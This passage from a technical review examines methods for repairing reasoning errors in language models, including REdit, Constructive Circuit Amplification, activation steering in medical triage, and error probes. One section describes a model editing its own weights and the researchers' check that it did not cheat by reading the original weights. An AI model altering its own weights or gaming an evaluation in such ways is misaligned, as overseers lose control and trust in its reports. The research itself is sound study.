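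2. Limit the side effects during those steps. A penalty discourages changes to predictions on problems the model already gets right, and a filter removes half of the part of each update that would most directly affect performance on the pattern in training.
3. Move the real model's weights slightly towards the average of the two copies. This favours changes that help with several patterns at once.

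After 200 rounds, a low-rank edit corrects the chosen problem by training on it alone for ten steps. The edit keeps each original matrix $W$ frozen, trains two thin matrices $B$ and $A$, and adds their product to give $W + BA$. For a 2,000 by 2,000 matrix, $B$ and $A$ might contain 32,000 trainable numbers instead of four million.

The edit is therefore small, but the reshaping before it is ordinary gradient training and needs many problems with known answers. The reshaping takes more than three hours for a model with 3 billion weights, at about a minute per round on four high-end processors. REdit avoids retraining for each new error only if the model can be reshaped once for many later edits.

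The published settings also leave some doubt about how strong the reshaping is. The formula for step 3 multiplies the copies' average change by a learning rate of one millionth. Under that formula, 200 rounds would add up to only about 0.02 percent of the average change in a temporary copy, so the code presumably applies the rate differently.

### Results on logic problems

The main tests used Qwen2.5-3B. AlphaEdit is a variant of fact editing that restricts each change to protect existing knowledge. Each cell gives generality, then locality.

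| Method | Easiest level | Middle level | Hardest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 60.7% / – | 53.2% / – | 45.1% / – |
| Low-rank edit alone | 63.8% / 84.9% | 58.4% / 91.5% | 50.1% / 92.3% |
| ROME | 67.8% / 89.8% | 61.3% / 93.1% | 51.5% / 94.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 67.9% / 87.0% | 58.8% / 93.3% | 54.2% / 92.2% |
| REdit | 74.1% / 94.3% | 64.8% / 94.3% | 55.0% / 94.4% |

At the easiest level, REdit removed about a third of the errors on the edited pattern, compared with 8 percent for a low-rank edit alone. After the REdit edit, the model still got about a quarter of the problems with that pattern wrong at the easiest level and 45 percent wrong at the hardest. Random guessing among three answers would get about a third right. REdit's lead over AlphaEdit at the hardest level is smaller than the reported margin of error.

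An edit with high locality can also spoil many answers in total, because every edit affects many other patterns. The number of problems in the dataset implies six patterns at the easiest level. Suppose each has 100 problems and the model starts with about 61 right on each. A REdit edit would add 13 right answers on its own pattern and spoil about 17 of the 304 right answers on the other five. A low-rank edit alone would add 3 and spoil 46. The true balance may be better, since locality doesn't count wrong answers that an edit corrects on other patterns, but Lei and colleagues do not report the net effect on all the problems.

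An edit could also raise generality through a shortcut. By the paper's definition, every problem with the same pattern has the same right answer, so making the model answer "False" more often could be enough. REdit's high locality makes a strong general preference for "False" unlikely, since that would ruin many answers on other patterns. But the model might have learned to answer "False" whenever a problem looks roughly like modus tollens. Problems like the aneurysm one, where a small change in the premises changes the right answer, would be a good test of this.

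It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the edit. The reshaped model was more accurate than the original at all three levels before the edit, most noticeably at the easiest. The other editing methods started from the original model, without this preparation. BIMT, which trains the model to form separate modules before the edit, reached 72.2 percent generality at the easiest level, close to REdit, but only 61.5 percent locality. A fairer control would give the model ordinary training on the same problems for as long, then apply the same low-rank edit.

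The reshaping seems to carry over to new patterns. When Lei and colleagues reshaped the model on 20 to 80 percent of the patterns and edited the rest, generality and locality were slightly lower than with full reshaping but higher than with none. The protective measures mainly helped locality. Removing the filter on updates lowered locality from 94.3 to 89.5 percent at the easiest level and generality by less than one percentage point.

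In a smaller model, Gemma 3 1B, REdit raised generality at the easiest level from 47.1 to 70.8 percent, compared with 69.4 percent for AlphaEdit. REdit's locality was only 80.6 percent, so each edit made about a fifth of the correct answers on other patterns wrong.

### Mathematics and dates

Lei and colleagues also tried REdit on 600 school-level math problems from TemplateGSM, a dataset in which each template produces many problems. In one problem, a woman sells 238 air fryers in April and 119 in May, and the model must give the total. Other problems from the same template change the name, the item and the numbers. REdit did better than every other method on both generality and locality, but every method did worse than it had on logic problems. The paper shows these results in a chart and gives no figures in the text.

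A model cannot solve these problems by learning one fixed answer, because new numbers usually change the total. A fixed answer also fails on a test of questions about dates, such as finding the day after Christmas Eve in a given year. On that test, REdit raised Qwen's accuracy from 41.5 to 57.6 percent with 90.7 percent locality, while a low-rank edit alone reached 44.2 percent accuracy with 87.6 percent locality. However, the patterns are narrow, and answering the Christmas Eve question for another year requires much less generalisation than recognising modus tollens in a new subject.

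In the logic and mathematics tests, Lei and colleagues instructed the model to give only its final answer. An edited rule might behave differently when the model writes out its reasoning, as edited facts did. They also made each edit separately, though a model with many faulty rules would need a series of edits. The hardest level alone has about 48 patterns, and ROME's damage to the DeepSeek model's mathematics went from slight to nearly total between ten and 100 edits.

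## Small weight changes chosen by tracing or by the model itself

REdit trains a model for hours before making a small edit. Constructive Circuit Amplification (CCA), a method from Apple and Northeastern University, skips this preparation. It traces which parts of the model favour the right next step in a solution and trains only those. A second approach lets a model inspect its own weights and write the changes itself, without any training.

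### Finding the word that spoils a solution

*Constructive Circuit Amplification* (Prakash, Ren and colleagues, 2025) looks for the single token that determines whether a solution succeeds, because most of the hundreds of tokens in a long solution have nothing to do with why it failed. In one example, Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, correctly works out that a group of 67 fourth graders has 38 girls and 29 boys. It then writes that 6 girls were absent, followed by the word "but". The model reaches the right answer if the next word is "the" and a wrong answer if it is "no".

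CCA finds such words and uses them in four steps:

1. Collect a right and a wrong solution to the same problem, one by greedy decoding and the other by random sampling.
2. Give the model the first token of the sampled solution and let it finish greedily, then the first two tokens, and so on. The pivotal token is the first one that changes the final answer from right to wrong, or from wrong to right.
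3. Find a small set of attention heads and MLP neurons that favour the right token over the wrong one when their output is doubled.
4. Train only those components to prefer the right token.

For step 3, every component $i$ gets a number $m_i$ between 0 and 1, and its output is multiplied by $1 + m_i$. The search then minimises

$$L = -(s_{\text{right}} - s_{\text{wrong}}) + \lambda \sum_i m_i$$

where $s$ is the model's score for each token. The second term penalises every component the search selects, so a larger $\lambda$ gives a smaller set. Step 4 changes the weights of the selected components for up to 50 training steps, and Prakash and colleagues keep the version that does best on 400 validation problems.

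CCA is therefore a form of targeted training. It also needs problems with known answers, because step 2 checks the final answer after every added token.

### Which part of the tracing helped

The problems came from GSM-Symbolic, which turns 100 GSM8K questions into templates with changeable names and numbers. Prakash and colleagues trained on templates where a model scored below 80 percent and tested on 2,000 new problems from all 100 templates. They compared CCA with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method similar to REdit's final low-rank edit.

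| Model | Before | CCA | CCA without step 3 | LoRA | Components selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.7% | 88.1% | 87.5% | 85.0% | 0.17% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 41.1% | 52.5% | 53.2% | 57.9% | 1.59% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 74.2% | 78.6% | 78.4% | 79.7% | 0.44% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.9% | 79.4% | 80.6% | 74.6% | 0.25% |

CCA removed a net 38 percent of Gemma 2 9B's errors and 17 to 21 percent of the other models' errors. Prakash and colleagues do not report how many correct answers it made wrong.

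The fourth column, the most informative, shows that accuracy was about the same without step 3, when training could change any component, so choosing the heads and neurons contributed little or nothing to the gains. Choosing the token mattered much more. When Prakash and colleagues instead used the first token at which the two solutions differed, which is often only a comma or a full stop, the gains fell from 4.4–11.4 points to 2.6–4.1 points.

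The main version shows little sign that restricting the training protects other abilities. Scores on two parts of the exam benchmark MMLU, and on two tests of factual knowledge and truthfulness, changed by −0.6 to +2.0 points, with or without step 3. The restriction did help in one case with the cruder choice of token, where Gemma 2 9B lost 4.0 points on trivia questions without it and 0.4 with it.

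The small percentages in the last column are also misleading, because a neuron and a whole attention head each count as one component. Gemma 2 2B has about 240,000 neurons but only 208 attention heads, and the search selected the query weights of 180 heads on average. The selected attention parts alone contain about 7 percent of the model's weights, so the change is less local than it appears from the 1.59 percent figure.

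LoRA beat CCA on two models and lost on the other two. It was sensitive to the size of the training steps. Gemma 2 9B scored 85.0 percent at the best setting and 66.8 percent at the next larger one. Prakash and colleagues trained CCA on pairs of right and wrong tokens but LoRA on the original problems. They argue that the pairs are part of their method and too few for LoRA, but training LoRA on them would show whether CCA's wins come from the data or from how it changes the weights.

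The test problems had new names and numbers but the same templates, so the results don't show whether CCA helps with new kinds of problems. Scores on MMLU's science and mathematics questions rose by at most 0.8 points.

### Giving a model its own weights

Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, left the whole procedure to the model. They worked with Qwen3.5 27B, an open model that writes long reasoning before it answers. In each session, it had:

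- its graded answers to a set of practice problems, showing how many were wrong and how many ran out of tokens
- 3,000 practice problems in competition mathematics, with answers
- up to 200 runs of Python code that could read and replace its weights
- up to 20 runs of the model being edited, either to answer practice problems with and without the edit or to record activations

The Python session blocked gradients and optimisers, so the model had to write every change as an explicit rule. One of the tools weakened a chosen direction $u$ in the output of a weight matrix $W$:

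$$\hat{W} = W - \alpha\, u u^{\top} W$$

For an input $x$, the new output is $Wx - \alpha\, u\,(u \cdot Wx)$. The edit works as permanent steering, with a strength that depends on how much of the direction $u$ is already in the output.

### Repairing planted damage

In the first task, Fan and colleagues damaged a copy of the model by replacing eight rows of the MLP output matrix in layer 30 of 64 with random noise 200 times as large as the matrix's usual spread of values. The damaged copy answered none of its 64 starting problems correctly. The undamaged model did the diagnosis, but could only read and run the damaged copy. The researchers told it that some values had been corrupted, but not where or how.

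The model first recorded activations, which grew sharply through the layers. It edited the earliest layers as the likely source of the problem, but this did not help. It then compared the largest weight with the median weight in most of the matrices that write to the residual stream. The largest weight was 1,397 times the median in layer 30's MLP matrix, and at most 162 times the median in the others it compared.

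Its first attempt to cap large weights, at five times the median, made more answers run out of tokens. It then capped weights at 15 times the median in the damaged matrix and 19 others from layers 0 to 10, which changed 0.013 percent of the weights in those matrices. It submitted this edit because its own tests supported it.

The repaired copy solved 66 of 200 new problems, compared with none before the repair and 117 for the original model. Because the copy had no right answers before the repair, this test could not show whether the repair would spoil any.

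Fan and colleagues then applied the parts of the edit separately. With only the damaged matrix capped, the model solved 110 problems, nearly as many as the original model. With only the other 19 capped, it solved one. The model had found the right matrix, but it also wrote that "the corruption is systematic across nearly all layers", and its changes to the healthy matrices reduced the number solved by 44. It never tested the layer 30 change by itself.

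Fan and colleagues also checked whether the model had cheated by opening the original weights, since nothing blocked it from reading files. They examined all of its code and found no attempt to do so. The repaired values also don't resemble the original ones, which supports this finding.

The repair worked without the original values because capping the eight rows made the noise small enough for the model to tolerate, though it did not rebuild the lost computation. The repaired rows were about 10 times as large overall as the originals, down from more than 200 times. Before the experiment, Fan and colleagues had found that noise 20 times the usual spread in the same rows did not lower accuracy on 24 easy problems. The model can evidently do without these rows as long as they don't overwhelm the rest of the computation.

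The repair carried over to images, although the model had tested it only on text. Across 600 problems from six image benchmarks, accuracy rose from 7.3 to 70.2 percent, compared with 84.3 percent for the original model. The repair corrected 388 answers and spoiled 11 of the 44 that had been right. The largest gain was on ScreenSpot-v2, in which a model must click the right place on a screen. Accuracy there rose from none of 100 screens to 89. Text and images pass through the same layer 30, so a repair there should help with both. Fan and colleagues did not use images to test the edits the model made to its undamaged self.

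Three smaller Qwen3.5 models, with 2, 4 and 9 billion weights, attempted the same task, but their damaged copies still scored zero. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability to repair a damaged copy emerges with scale, though they ran only one repair session per size.

### Editing the undamaged model

In the second task, the 27B model edited its own undamaged weights. Its main visible fault was that it often failed to finish its answers, though the ones it finished were usually right. Sometimes it found the right result but then repeated the same sentence until it reached the 16,384-token limit. One answer contained the same sentence 549 times.

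About a third of its answers to new problems ran out of tokens, but only 5.6 percent ended in such a loop. Many of the others were too long.

In the first session, the model withdrew its edit because the edit helped on ten looping problems but not on a broader set of 30. In the next session, Fan and colleagues lowered the token limit to 4,096 so that the model could run more tests. The model compared activations from 20 finished and 20 unfinished answers. Editing the late layers, where the two groups differed most, mostly made the model worse. The model then removed 5 percent of the difference from the output of layer 8, and this edit did better in all three tests.

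Fan and colleagues later ran eight sessions with an added safeguard. Before the model decided whether to submit an edit, the edit was tested on problems the model could not see. The model withdrew in five sessions and submitted an edit in three. One of these edits made no clear difference. The table shows the other two and the earlier layer 8 edit, tested on 490 new problems with eight answers per problem. The original model got 57.2 percent right.

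| Edit | Right after the edit | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaken one direction in layer 8 | 58.3% | 289 (17%) | 247 (11%) |
| Reverse one direction in the last layer (session 2) | 61.3% | 403 (24%) | 246 (11%) |
| Make older text fade faster in 48 layers (session 8) | 63.8% | 439 (26%) | 182 (8%) |

The last edit was the simplest. Most of the model's layers use linear attention, which keeps a running summary of the earlier text instead of looking back at each token. The model added 0.5 to a setting that controls how quickly this summary changes. Its stated reason was that long reasoning would be less likely to get stuck if the summary faded faster. The share of answers that ran out of tokens fell from 33.6 to 26.1 percent, but nobody tested the explanation separately.

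The rates in the table overstate the edits' effects in both directions, because some answers would have changed without any edit. The model doesn't always produce the same answer, even with the same weights and random seed. The net gains from the last two edits are much too large to be due to this variation. The layer 8 edit's gain of 1.1 points only just passed the test that Fan and colleagues had chosen in advance.

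All eight sessions started from the original weights, so the model never improved on an earlier edit. The three submitted edits just happened to come in order of increasing accuracy, which is weak support for the claim that the model "keeps getting better."

Fan and colleagues also don't compare the edits with random changes of equal size, or with simpler ways of making a model finish, such as interrupting the reasoning shortly before the limit and asking for an answer. If that recovered as many answers, the gain in accuracy wouldn't require editing the weights, though the edits would still save tokens.

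### Planted damage and faults from training

Fan and colleagues give a good reason for planting damage. When a model fails to repair an ordinary fault, it may lack the skill, or the fault may have no cause that a small edit can remove. Planted damage rules out the second explanation, because there is certainly a small edit that fixes it.

But the planted damage was unusually easy to find. Its weights were so large that a simple comparison revealed them, without any understanding of how the model solves problems. Training rarely leaves one matrix with weights so much larger than the rest, and a model that multiplies before dealing with the brackets may have no abnormal weights. The experiment could not have used much subtler damage, since noise 60 times the usual spread barely affected accuracy.

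The damaged copy also got none of the mathematics problems right, so a crude repair could not spoil any correct answers there. A reasoning error usually occurs in a model that gets many other answers right using the same components, and the repair has to preserve those answers. With much the same tools, the same 27B model raised the damaged copy's score by 33 points but its own by at most 6.6, and it spoiled some of its own right answers in the process.

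Even a fault that arose in training can have a small, effective repair. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to improve the mathematics of Qwen3.5 0.8B, a much smaller model that tends to get stuck in loops. Astra changed 0.016 percent of Qwen's weights, and accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 7.9 to 48.1 percent. Qwen's score on an instruction-following test also tripled, although the edit was meant for mathematics.

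Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* that Astra had some help finding this fault, because the prompt named looping as a possible problem. They also show that the edit is equivalent to steering along a fixed direction, which Astra computed from short artificial texts with and without repetition. Honnibal (2026) notes in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading* that Astra did this by writing Python programs, not by reading the raw weights alone.

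Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, adds that the small model had one specific fault that made it fail any problem requiring a long solution, and was not really bad at mathematics. This probably explains why such a small edit helped so much, and it makes the case a poor guide to errors in which a model finishes its solution but takes a wrong step.

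Researchers could run a closer test by planting a reasoning error through training. For example, they could fine-tune a model on solutions that ignore brackets until it reliably made that mistake but still solved other problems. They would know which weights had changed, as in Fan and colleagues' experiment, but no weight would stand out by its size. They could also detect a repair that simply suppressed multiplication, because the model would start to fail problems it had solved before.

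## Missed emergencies in medical triage

Basu and colleagues tested whether a signal in a model's activations that separates one kind of case from another was enough to correct a model that overlooked medical emergencies. Researchers may have only such a signal when an error arises naturally, whereas they know what a repair has to change when they have planted the fault themselves.

The study used 400 patient cases. A physician wrote half of them, and the rest were anonymised messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Three physicians judged 144 cases hazardous and 256 harmless. The hazards included severe allergic reactions and dangerous drug combinations. The models wrote a free-text recommendation for each case, and a program searched it for phrases such as "call 911" or "contact your provider". Any match counted as detecting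 a hazard.

By this count, Qwen2.5 7B detected 65 of the 144 hazards and wrongly flagged 40 harmless cases. A probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.98. Basu and colleagues describe this as a 53-percentage-point gap between what the model encodes and what it outputs.

### Four repairs

For concept steering, Basu and colleagues used a different model, Steerling-8B, which has a layer of 33,732 labelled medical concepts, each with an activation between 0 and 1. For each case, they picked the 20 concepts whose activations differed most between detected and missed hazards in the other cases, then set those activations to fixed values.

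The other repairs used Qwen. One used an SAE trained on layer 14, which had 3,695 features associated with hazards, and raised the top 20 to their average level in detected hazards, or to twice that level. The remaining two, called activation patching and truthfulness separator vector steering, both steered at the last token of the prompt, along the average activation for detected hazards minus the average for missed ones, scaled to length 1. Patching used layer 22 and the separator vector used layer 23, so these were one method applied at neighbouring layers.

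| Change | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards spoiled | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling: hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | −8 |
| Steerling: hazard concepts set high | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 | −5 |
| Steerling: random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 | −3 |
| Qwen: SAE features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen: patching, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | 0 |
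| Qwen: patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | +11 |
| Qwen: separating direction, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen: separating direction, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | +15 |
| Qwen: random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen: random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 | −6 |

The Steerling figures cover only the cases written by the physician.

### Why concept steering and the SAE failed

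The Steerling result may have little to do with concepts. The concepts chosen for steering were already almost inactive, with average activations of 0.053 in detected hazards and 0.051 in missed ones. Setting them to zero was a tiny change, yet it flipped 42 of 132 answers.

Random sampling could explain this. Basu and colleagues generated Steerling's original answers by picking tokens with some randomness, and they mention switching to greedy decoding only for patching and the separating direction. With sampling, a tiny change can lead to very different text. After the random change, Steerling detected 44 of the 132 hazards, or one third. If each new answer had been an independent draw with that detection rate, Steerling would have corrected about 28 missed hazards and lost about 31 detections, close to the actual 26 and 29. Running the unchanged model twice with different random seeds would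 show how many answers change without steering, but the paper doesn't report this test.

The SAE was too poorly trained to be a fair test. Basu and colleagues trained it on 62,662 tokens, all from the same 400 cases, whereas Zhao and colleagues used 10 billion tokens for the transcoders that flagged wrong arithmetic steps. The SAE also wasn't sparse. On average, 1,455 of its 16,384 features were active at each token, so each one is unlikely to stand for a single idea such as an allergic reaction.

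Basu and colleagues describe replacing the residual stream at layer 14 with the SAE's reconstruction of it. This would normally lose information, so even a bad SAE should have had some effect. But no detection changed in any condition, including the one with random features, while a small random perturbation at layer 23 came with 14 changed answers. They suggest that information bypassed the altered layer through the residual stream, which is hard to reconcile with their method because they say they replaced that stream. Their code may not have applied the change at all, and they describe no check that would rule this out.

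### The separating direction

Steering along the separating direction did best, raising the number of detected hazards from 65 to 80. Basu and colleagues could not finish the random control at strength 10 within their four-hour computing limit, so there is no random baseline at that strength. At strength 5, the separating direction produced a net gain of 10, while the random direction produced a net loss of 6. This is reasonable evidence that the direction matters, although the number of cases is small.

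The measured gain may still be too high. Basu and colleagues calculated the direction from the same 144 hazards on which they tested it. Each activation is a list of 3,584 numbers, so an average difference based on so few cases partly reflects the peculiarities of those cases. They also tried several strengths on these cases, and picking the best of several results tends to overstate the gain.

The paper also doesn't report how steering affected the 216 harmless cases that Qwen had handled correctly. A direction that made the model recommend a doctor more often would correct missed hazards and cause few new misses, but it would also increase false alarms. More than 15 additional false alarms would cancel the gain in overall accuracy. Accepting more false alarms to catch more emergencies might be reasonable in medicine, where a missed emergency usually does more harm than an unnecessary call,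 but the paper gives no figures for judging that trade.

### How big was the gap?

The 53-point gap comes from subtracting a detection rate of 45 percent from an AUROC of 98 percent, but the two are different quantities. AUROC measures how well the probe ranks cases, while a detection rate depends on the threshold for calling a case hazardous. A model can rank cases almost perfectly and still miss half the hazards if its threshold is too strict.

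Comparing accuracy is fairer. The probe classified 96 percent of the cases correctly, while Qwen answered 281 of 400 correctly, or 70 percent, a gap of 26 points.

Part of that gap comes from the program that scored the answers. The prompt said that a care coordinator had shared the patient's message, so Qwen often wrote advice such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". This advice is sensible for a coordinator, but it didn't match the program's list of phrases. When Basu and colleagues used a refined program that recognised more of these replies, Qwen's detections rose from 65 to 105. So Qwen had recommended some action for about half of the 79 "missed" hazards.

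Basu and colleagues argue that this doesn't bias their estimates of the repairs because the same program read the steered and unsteered answers, but steering can change wording. They built the separating direction by comparing replies that contained the listed phrases with replies that didn't, so it may partly represent how Qwen phrases advice. Some of the 19 corrections could be only changes in wording, such as from "contact the patient's provider" to "contact your provider". Scoring the steered answers with the refined program would show whether they are.

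The probe's accuracy is also hard to interpret, because hazards were far more common in one source of cases than in the other. The physician's set had 132 hazards and 68 harmless cases, while the real messages had 12 hazards and 188 harmless cases. A classifier that called every physician-written case hazardous and every real message harmless would be right 80 percent of the time, with an AUROC of 0.83. The probe did much better, so it used more than the source. But its AUROC was already 0.96 at the first layer tested, where the model has done little processing, and it used activations averaged over the whole prompt. Vocabulary and writing style could therefore explain most of its performance. Training and testing it only on the physician-written cases would remove the difference in source.

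Basu and colleagues overstate their evidence when they conclude that it suggests "fundamental limitations" of steering during a run. The SAE test reveals little about SAEs, and the concept test may mostly have measured random variation. The remaining method helped on balance, but it left 60 of the 79 supposed errors in place, and the true number of errors is uncertain.

Triage is also a single judgement. Some cases require combining facts, such as two drugs that interact, but the study didn't look for a faulty intermediate step or try to correct one.

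### Directions for reading and directions for changing

Even a perfect probe may point in a direction that is useless for steering. Let $m$ be the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one, and let $g$ be the gradient of $m$, which gives the direction in activation space that raises $m$ fastest. Steering along a direction $v$ with a small strength $\alpha$ then changes the lead by about

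$$\Delta m \approx \alpha\, g \cdot v$$

A probe learns a direction $w$ along which the two groups of cases differ, but its training doesn't require $g \cdot w$ to be large. If the later layers don't use what the probe reads, pushing along $w$ will have little effect on the answer.

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) measured the angle between two such directions. They asked Gemma 2 2B about real places and invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". A probe separated the two kinds of question perfectly from layer 5 onwards, but the model usually still made up answers about the invented places. Adding the average difference in activations between the two kinds of question made it invent answers more often.

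A second detection direction, built from the model's output weights for cautious and confident opening words, reduced invented answers from about 70 to 40 percent. It was about 83 degrees from the direction that made the model decline to answer, so a push along the detection direction had a refusal component only 12 percent of its length. Rotating the detection direction 15 degrees towards refusal would raise this to about 37 percent. With that rotation, the model declined 73 percent of questions about obviously invented names and 60 percent of those about plausible invented names. It also wrongly declined 1.8 percent of real questions.

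The angle between the direction that detects a behaviour and the direction that controls it doesn't work as a general test of whether steering will succeed. Galeone and colleagues found that a single direction could both detect and control whether the model wrapped its output in formatting marks. But when they built the two directions separately, the angles between them were close to what chance would produce, whether or not a behaviour could be steered.

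A single direction may contain too little of the relevant information. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that steering along a direction associated with a particular action produced that action in 3.6 percent of cases, the same rate as for a random direction. Replacing the whole internal state over 12 tokens with one from another run produced the action in 20.8 percent. This replacement might have worked by importing the other run's decision, so it doesn't show that the model could have corrected its own.

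### Writing the probe's answer into the model

A more successful method deals with the mismatch directly. Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained two probes on the same activations. One predicted the right option and the other predicted the option the model would choose. Their method, KAPPA, finds the new activation $h'$ closest to the original activation $h$ for which

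$$W_{\text{choice}}^{\top} h' = W_{\text{right}}^{\top} h$$

Each column of $W$ scores one option (the formula leaves out constant terms). After the change, the part of the activation that predicts the model's choice carries the other probe's scores for the right answer.

Park and colleagues compared the probe and the model by accuracy, so their gaps are easier to interpret than the one in the triage study. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probe beat the model by 19.6 points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. It led by only 2.5 to 5.5 points on three reasoning tests across Llama and Qwen, and by almost nothing on most tests of general knowledge.

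Park and colleagues report that KAPPA raised accuracy more than earlier run-time methods did. But KAPPA works by transferring the probe's prediction to the model, so its gains should be small where the probe is only slightly more accurate than the model, as on reasoning tasks. For a multiple-choice question, a user could also use the probe's answer directly. KAPPA would be more useful for open-ended answers, which a probe can't write, and they found that it carried over to some of these.

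### Error signals in written reasoning

Their reasoning tests required an answer without written steps. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) examined full written solutions to competition mathematics problems. A probe on Qwen2.5 3B predicted with an AUROC of 0.95 whether a solution was wrong. When the researchers asked the model to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, its ratings averaged 4.55 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones.

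They then tried to use the signal in several ways:

- **Steering.** Removing the probe's direction while the model wrote raised the 3B model's accuracy by at most 3 points and the 7B model's by at most 4. The strongest setting lowered the 3B model's accuracy by 6.
- **Choosing among attempts.** The 3B model wrote 12 solutions per problem, and at least one was right for 88 percent of problems. Picking the solution with the lowest error score gave 62 percent accuracy, compared with 56 percent for a random pick and 75 percent for the most common answer.
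- **Asking for a revision.** Revising every solution lowered accuracy by 3 points. Revising only solutions known to be wrong raised it by 1.

The second result suggests that the probe partly measured how hard each problem was. Knowing the difficulty helps separate right from wrong solutions across different problems, but not choose between 12 attempts at the same one. Yuan and colleagues checked 18 problems for which the 3B model had written both right and wrong solutions. Wrong solutions still had higher error scores, but the difference was much smaller, equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.65 if the scores follow a bell curve.

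Yuan and colleagues call the signal "diagnostic, not causal", mainly because of a patching experiment. They copied activations from a correct solution into a new attempt at the same problem, which cut the 3B model's accuracy from 65 to 35 percent. Averaging the two sets of activations cut it to zero. But two solutions have different words at each position, so the patches probably mixed incompatible contexts, much as whole-layer patches produced gibberish in the 9.8 experiment. Damage of this kind is weak evidence about whether the error signal has any influence.

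In the same experiment, however, subtracting the error direction raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33 to 47 percent. These percentages fit a test of 15 problems, which would make the gain two more right answers, so the test was too small to show whether the subtraction worked.

In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) ran a much larger test on 1,273 medical exam questions, using Llama 3.1 8B. Liu tried to correct "overthinking", where the model answers a question correctly in at least six of ten attempts but gets it wrong in a particular long one. None of the 29 steering settings reliably improved accuracy. The method itself worked, since the same code could change the model's tendency to refuse requests.

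Erasing the direction associated with overthinking corrected 131 answers but spoiled 177, while erasing random directions made almost no difference on average. Liu takes this as a sign that the direction overlaps with activity the model needs for right answers. A small trained network that changed activations more flexibly corrected 140 answers, about a third of the wrong ones, and spoiled 104, about an eighth of the right ones, for a net gain of 2.8 points.

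Liu's error signal was weak. The probe separated overthinking from other failures with 71.6 percent accuracy, compared with 66.7 percent for always guessing the more common type. The failed steering is therefore poor evidence about whether steering would work when a model represents an error clearly. The model also usually got these questions right on other attempts, so there may have been no stable fault to repair. Taking the most common of ten answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points but required ten times as much computation.

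In the number-puzzle study *ChainSearch*, Nwadike and colleagues had a cleaner signal because they could calculate after every step whether the target was still reachable. Steering didn't reliably keep it reachable, and more frequent steering mainly spoiled more answers.

### Detecting a mistake that doesn't matter

A probe may also detect a real mistake that has little to do with the final answer. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted wrong intermediate results in arithmetic problems of two to four steps. Their probes detected the altered problems with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five model setups, but they were no better than chance at predicting whether the planted mistake would lead to a wrong final answer.

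When the researchers had the model redo the suspicious step, the probe flagged errors far less often, but the repair made right answers wrong nearly as often as it corrected wrong ones. The models solved only 23 to 31 percent of the problems without a planted mistake, and planting one lowered this by 4 to 8 percentage points. Removing the mistake could therefore help with only a small share of the failures. A gentler repair sampled four versions of the next step and kept the one that the probe rated least like an error. In Llama 3.1 8B, it corrected four wrong answers and made no right answers wrong.

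### Where the signal helped

*LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (Sun, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports modest gains on written solutions to GSM8K word problems. Just before Llama 3.1 8B gave its final answer, a classifier used the model's activations to predict whether the answer would be wrong. When it predicted an error, the researchers inserted the start of another step, which prompted the model to continue reasoning.

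The classifier flagged about 162 of 1,319 solutions, of which 90 were wrong. The extra step corrected 26 of the wrong answers but made 14 correct ones wrong, a net gain of 12 answers, or 0.9 percentage points. Adding a step to every solution lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. The method used activations to decide when to intervene, but the corrections came from more written reasoning.

Sun and colleagues also steered the model's activations. They averaged the activations from correct solutions at each step to get a typical path, then nudged the model's activations back toward it when they deviated too far. Accuracy rose from 75.4 to 83.0 percent on six-step problems and from 67.7 to 75.4 percent on seven-step problems. These percentages are consistent with 171 and 65 problems, which would mean about 18 more correct answers in total. Accuracy hardly changed on shorter problems, which made up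 most of the test. At least 97 percent of the answers that were already correct stayed correct. The main results don't include a comparison with random nudges of the same size.

The classifier's performance depended on the kind of problem. Its AUROC was 0.87 on GSM8K with a fixed format, 0.73 on harder mathematics, and 0.60 on GSM8K when the model could choose its own format.

A probe can also be useful without any repair. Liu used one to decide which medical questions the model should leave unanswered. When the model answered only the 60 percent with the best probe scores, its accuracy was 72.3 percent, 5.5 points higher than on the full set. Basu and colleagues propose using a probe similarly in triage, to send suspicious cases to a person. Such a monitor would have to work on real patient messages, and their dataset contains only 12 hazardous ones.

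## Does finding the responsible part show what to change?

Most of the repairs described so far began by searching for the part of the model that caused an error, on the assumption that this is the part to change. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption on facts, which researchers already had ways to locate and edit in models.

They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, completes correctly. To locate each fact, they applied the tracing method behind ROME, restoring five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. The tracing effect is the share of the right answer's lost probability that comes back. Separately, they used ROME to write a false answer into one of nine layers and scored the edit as

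$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the false answer. If tracing shows where to edit, an edit should work best in the layers where tracing finds the fact.

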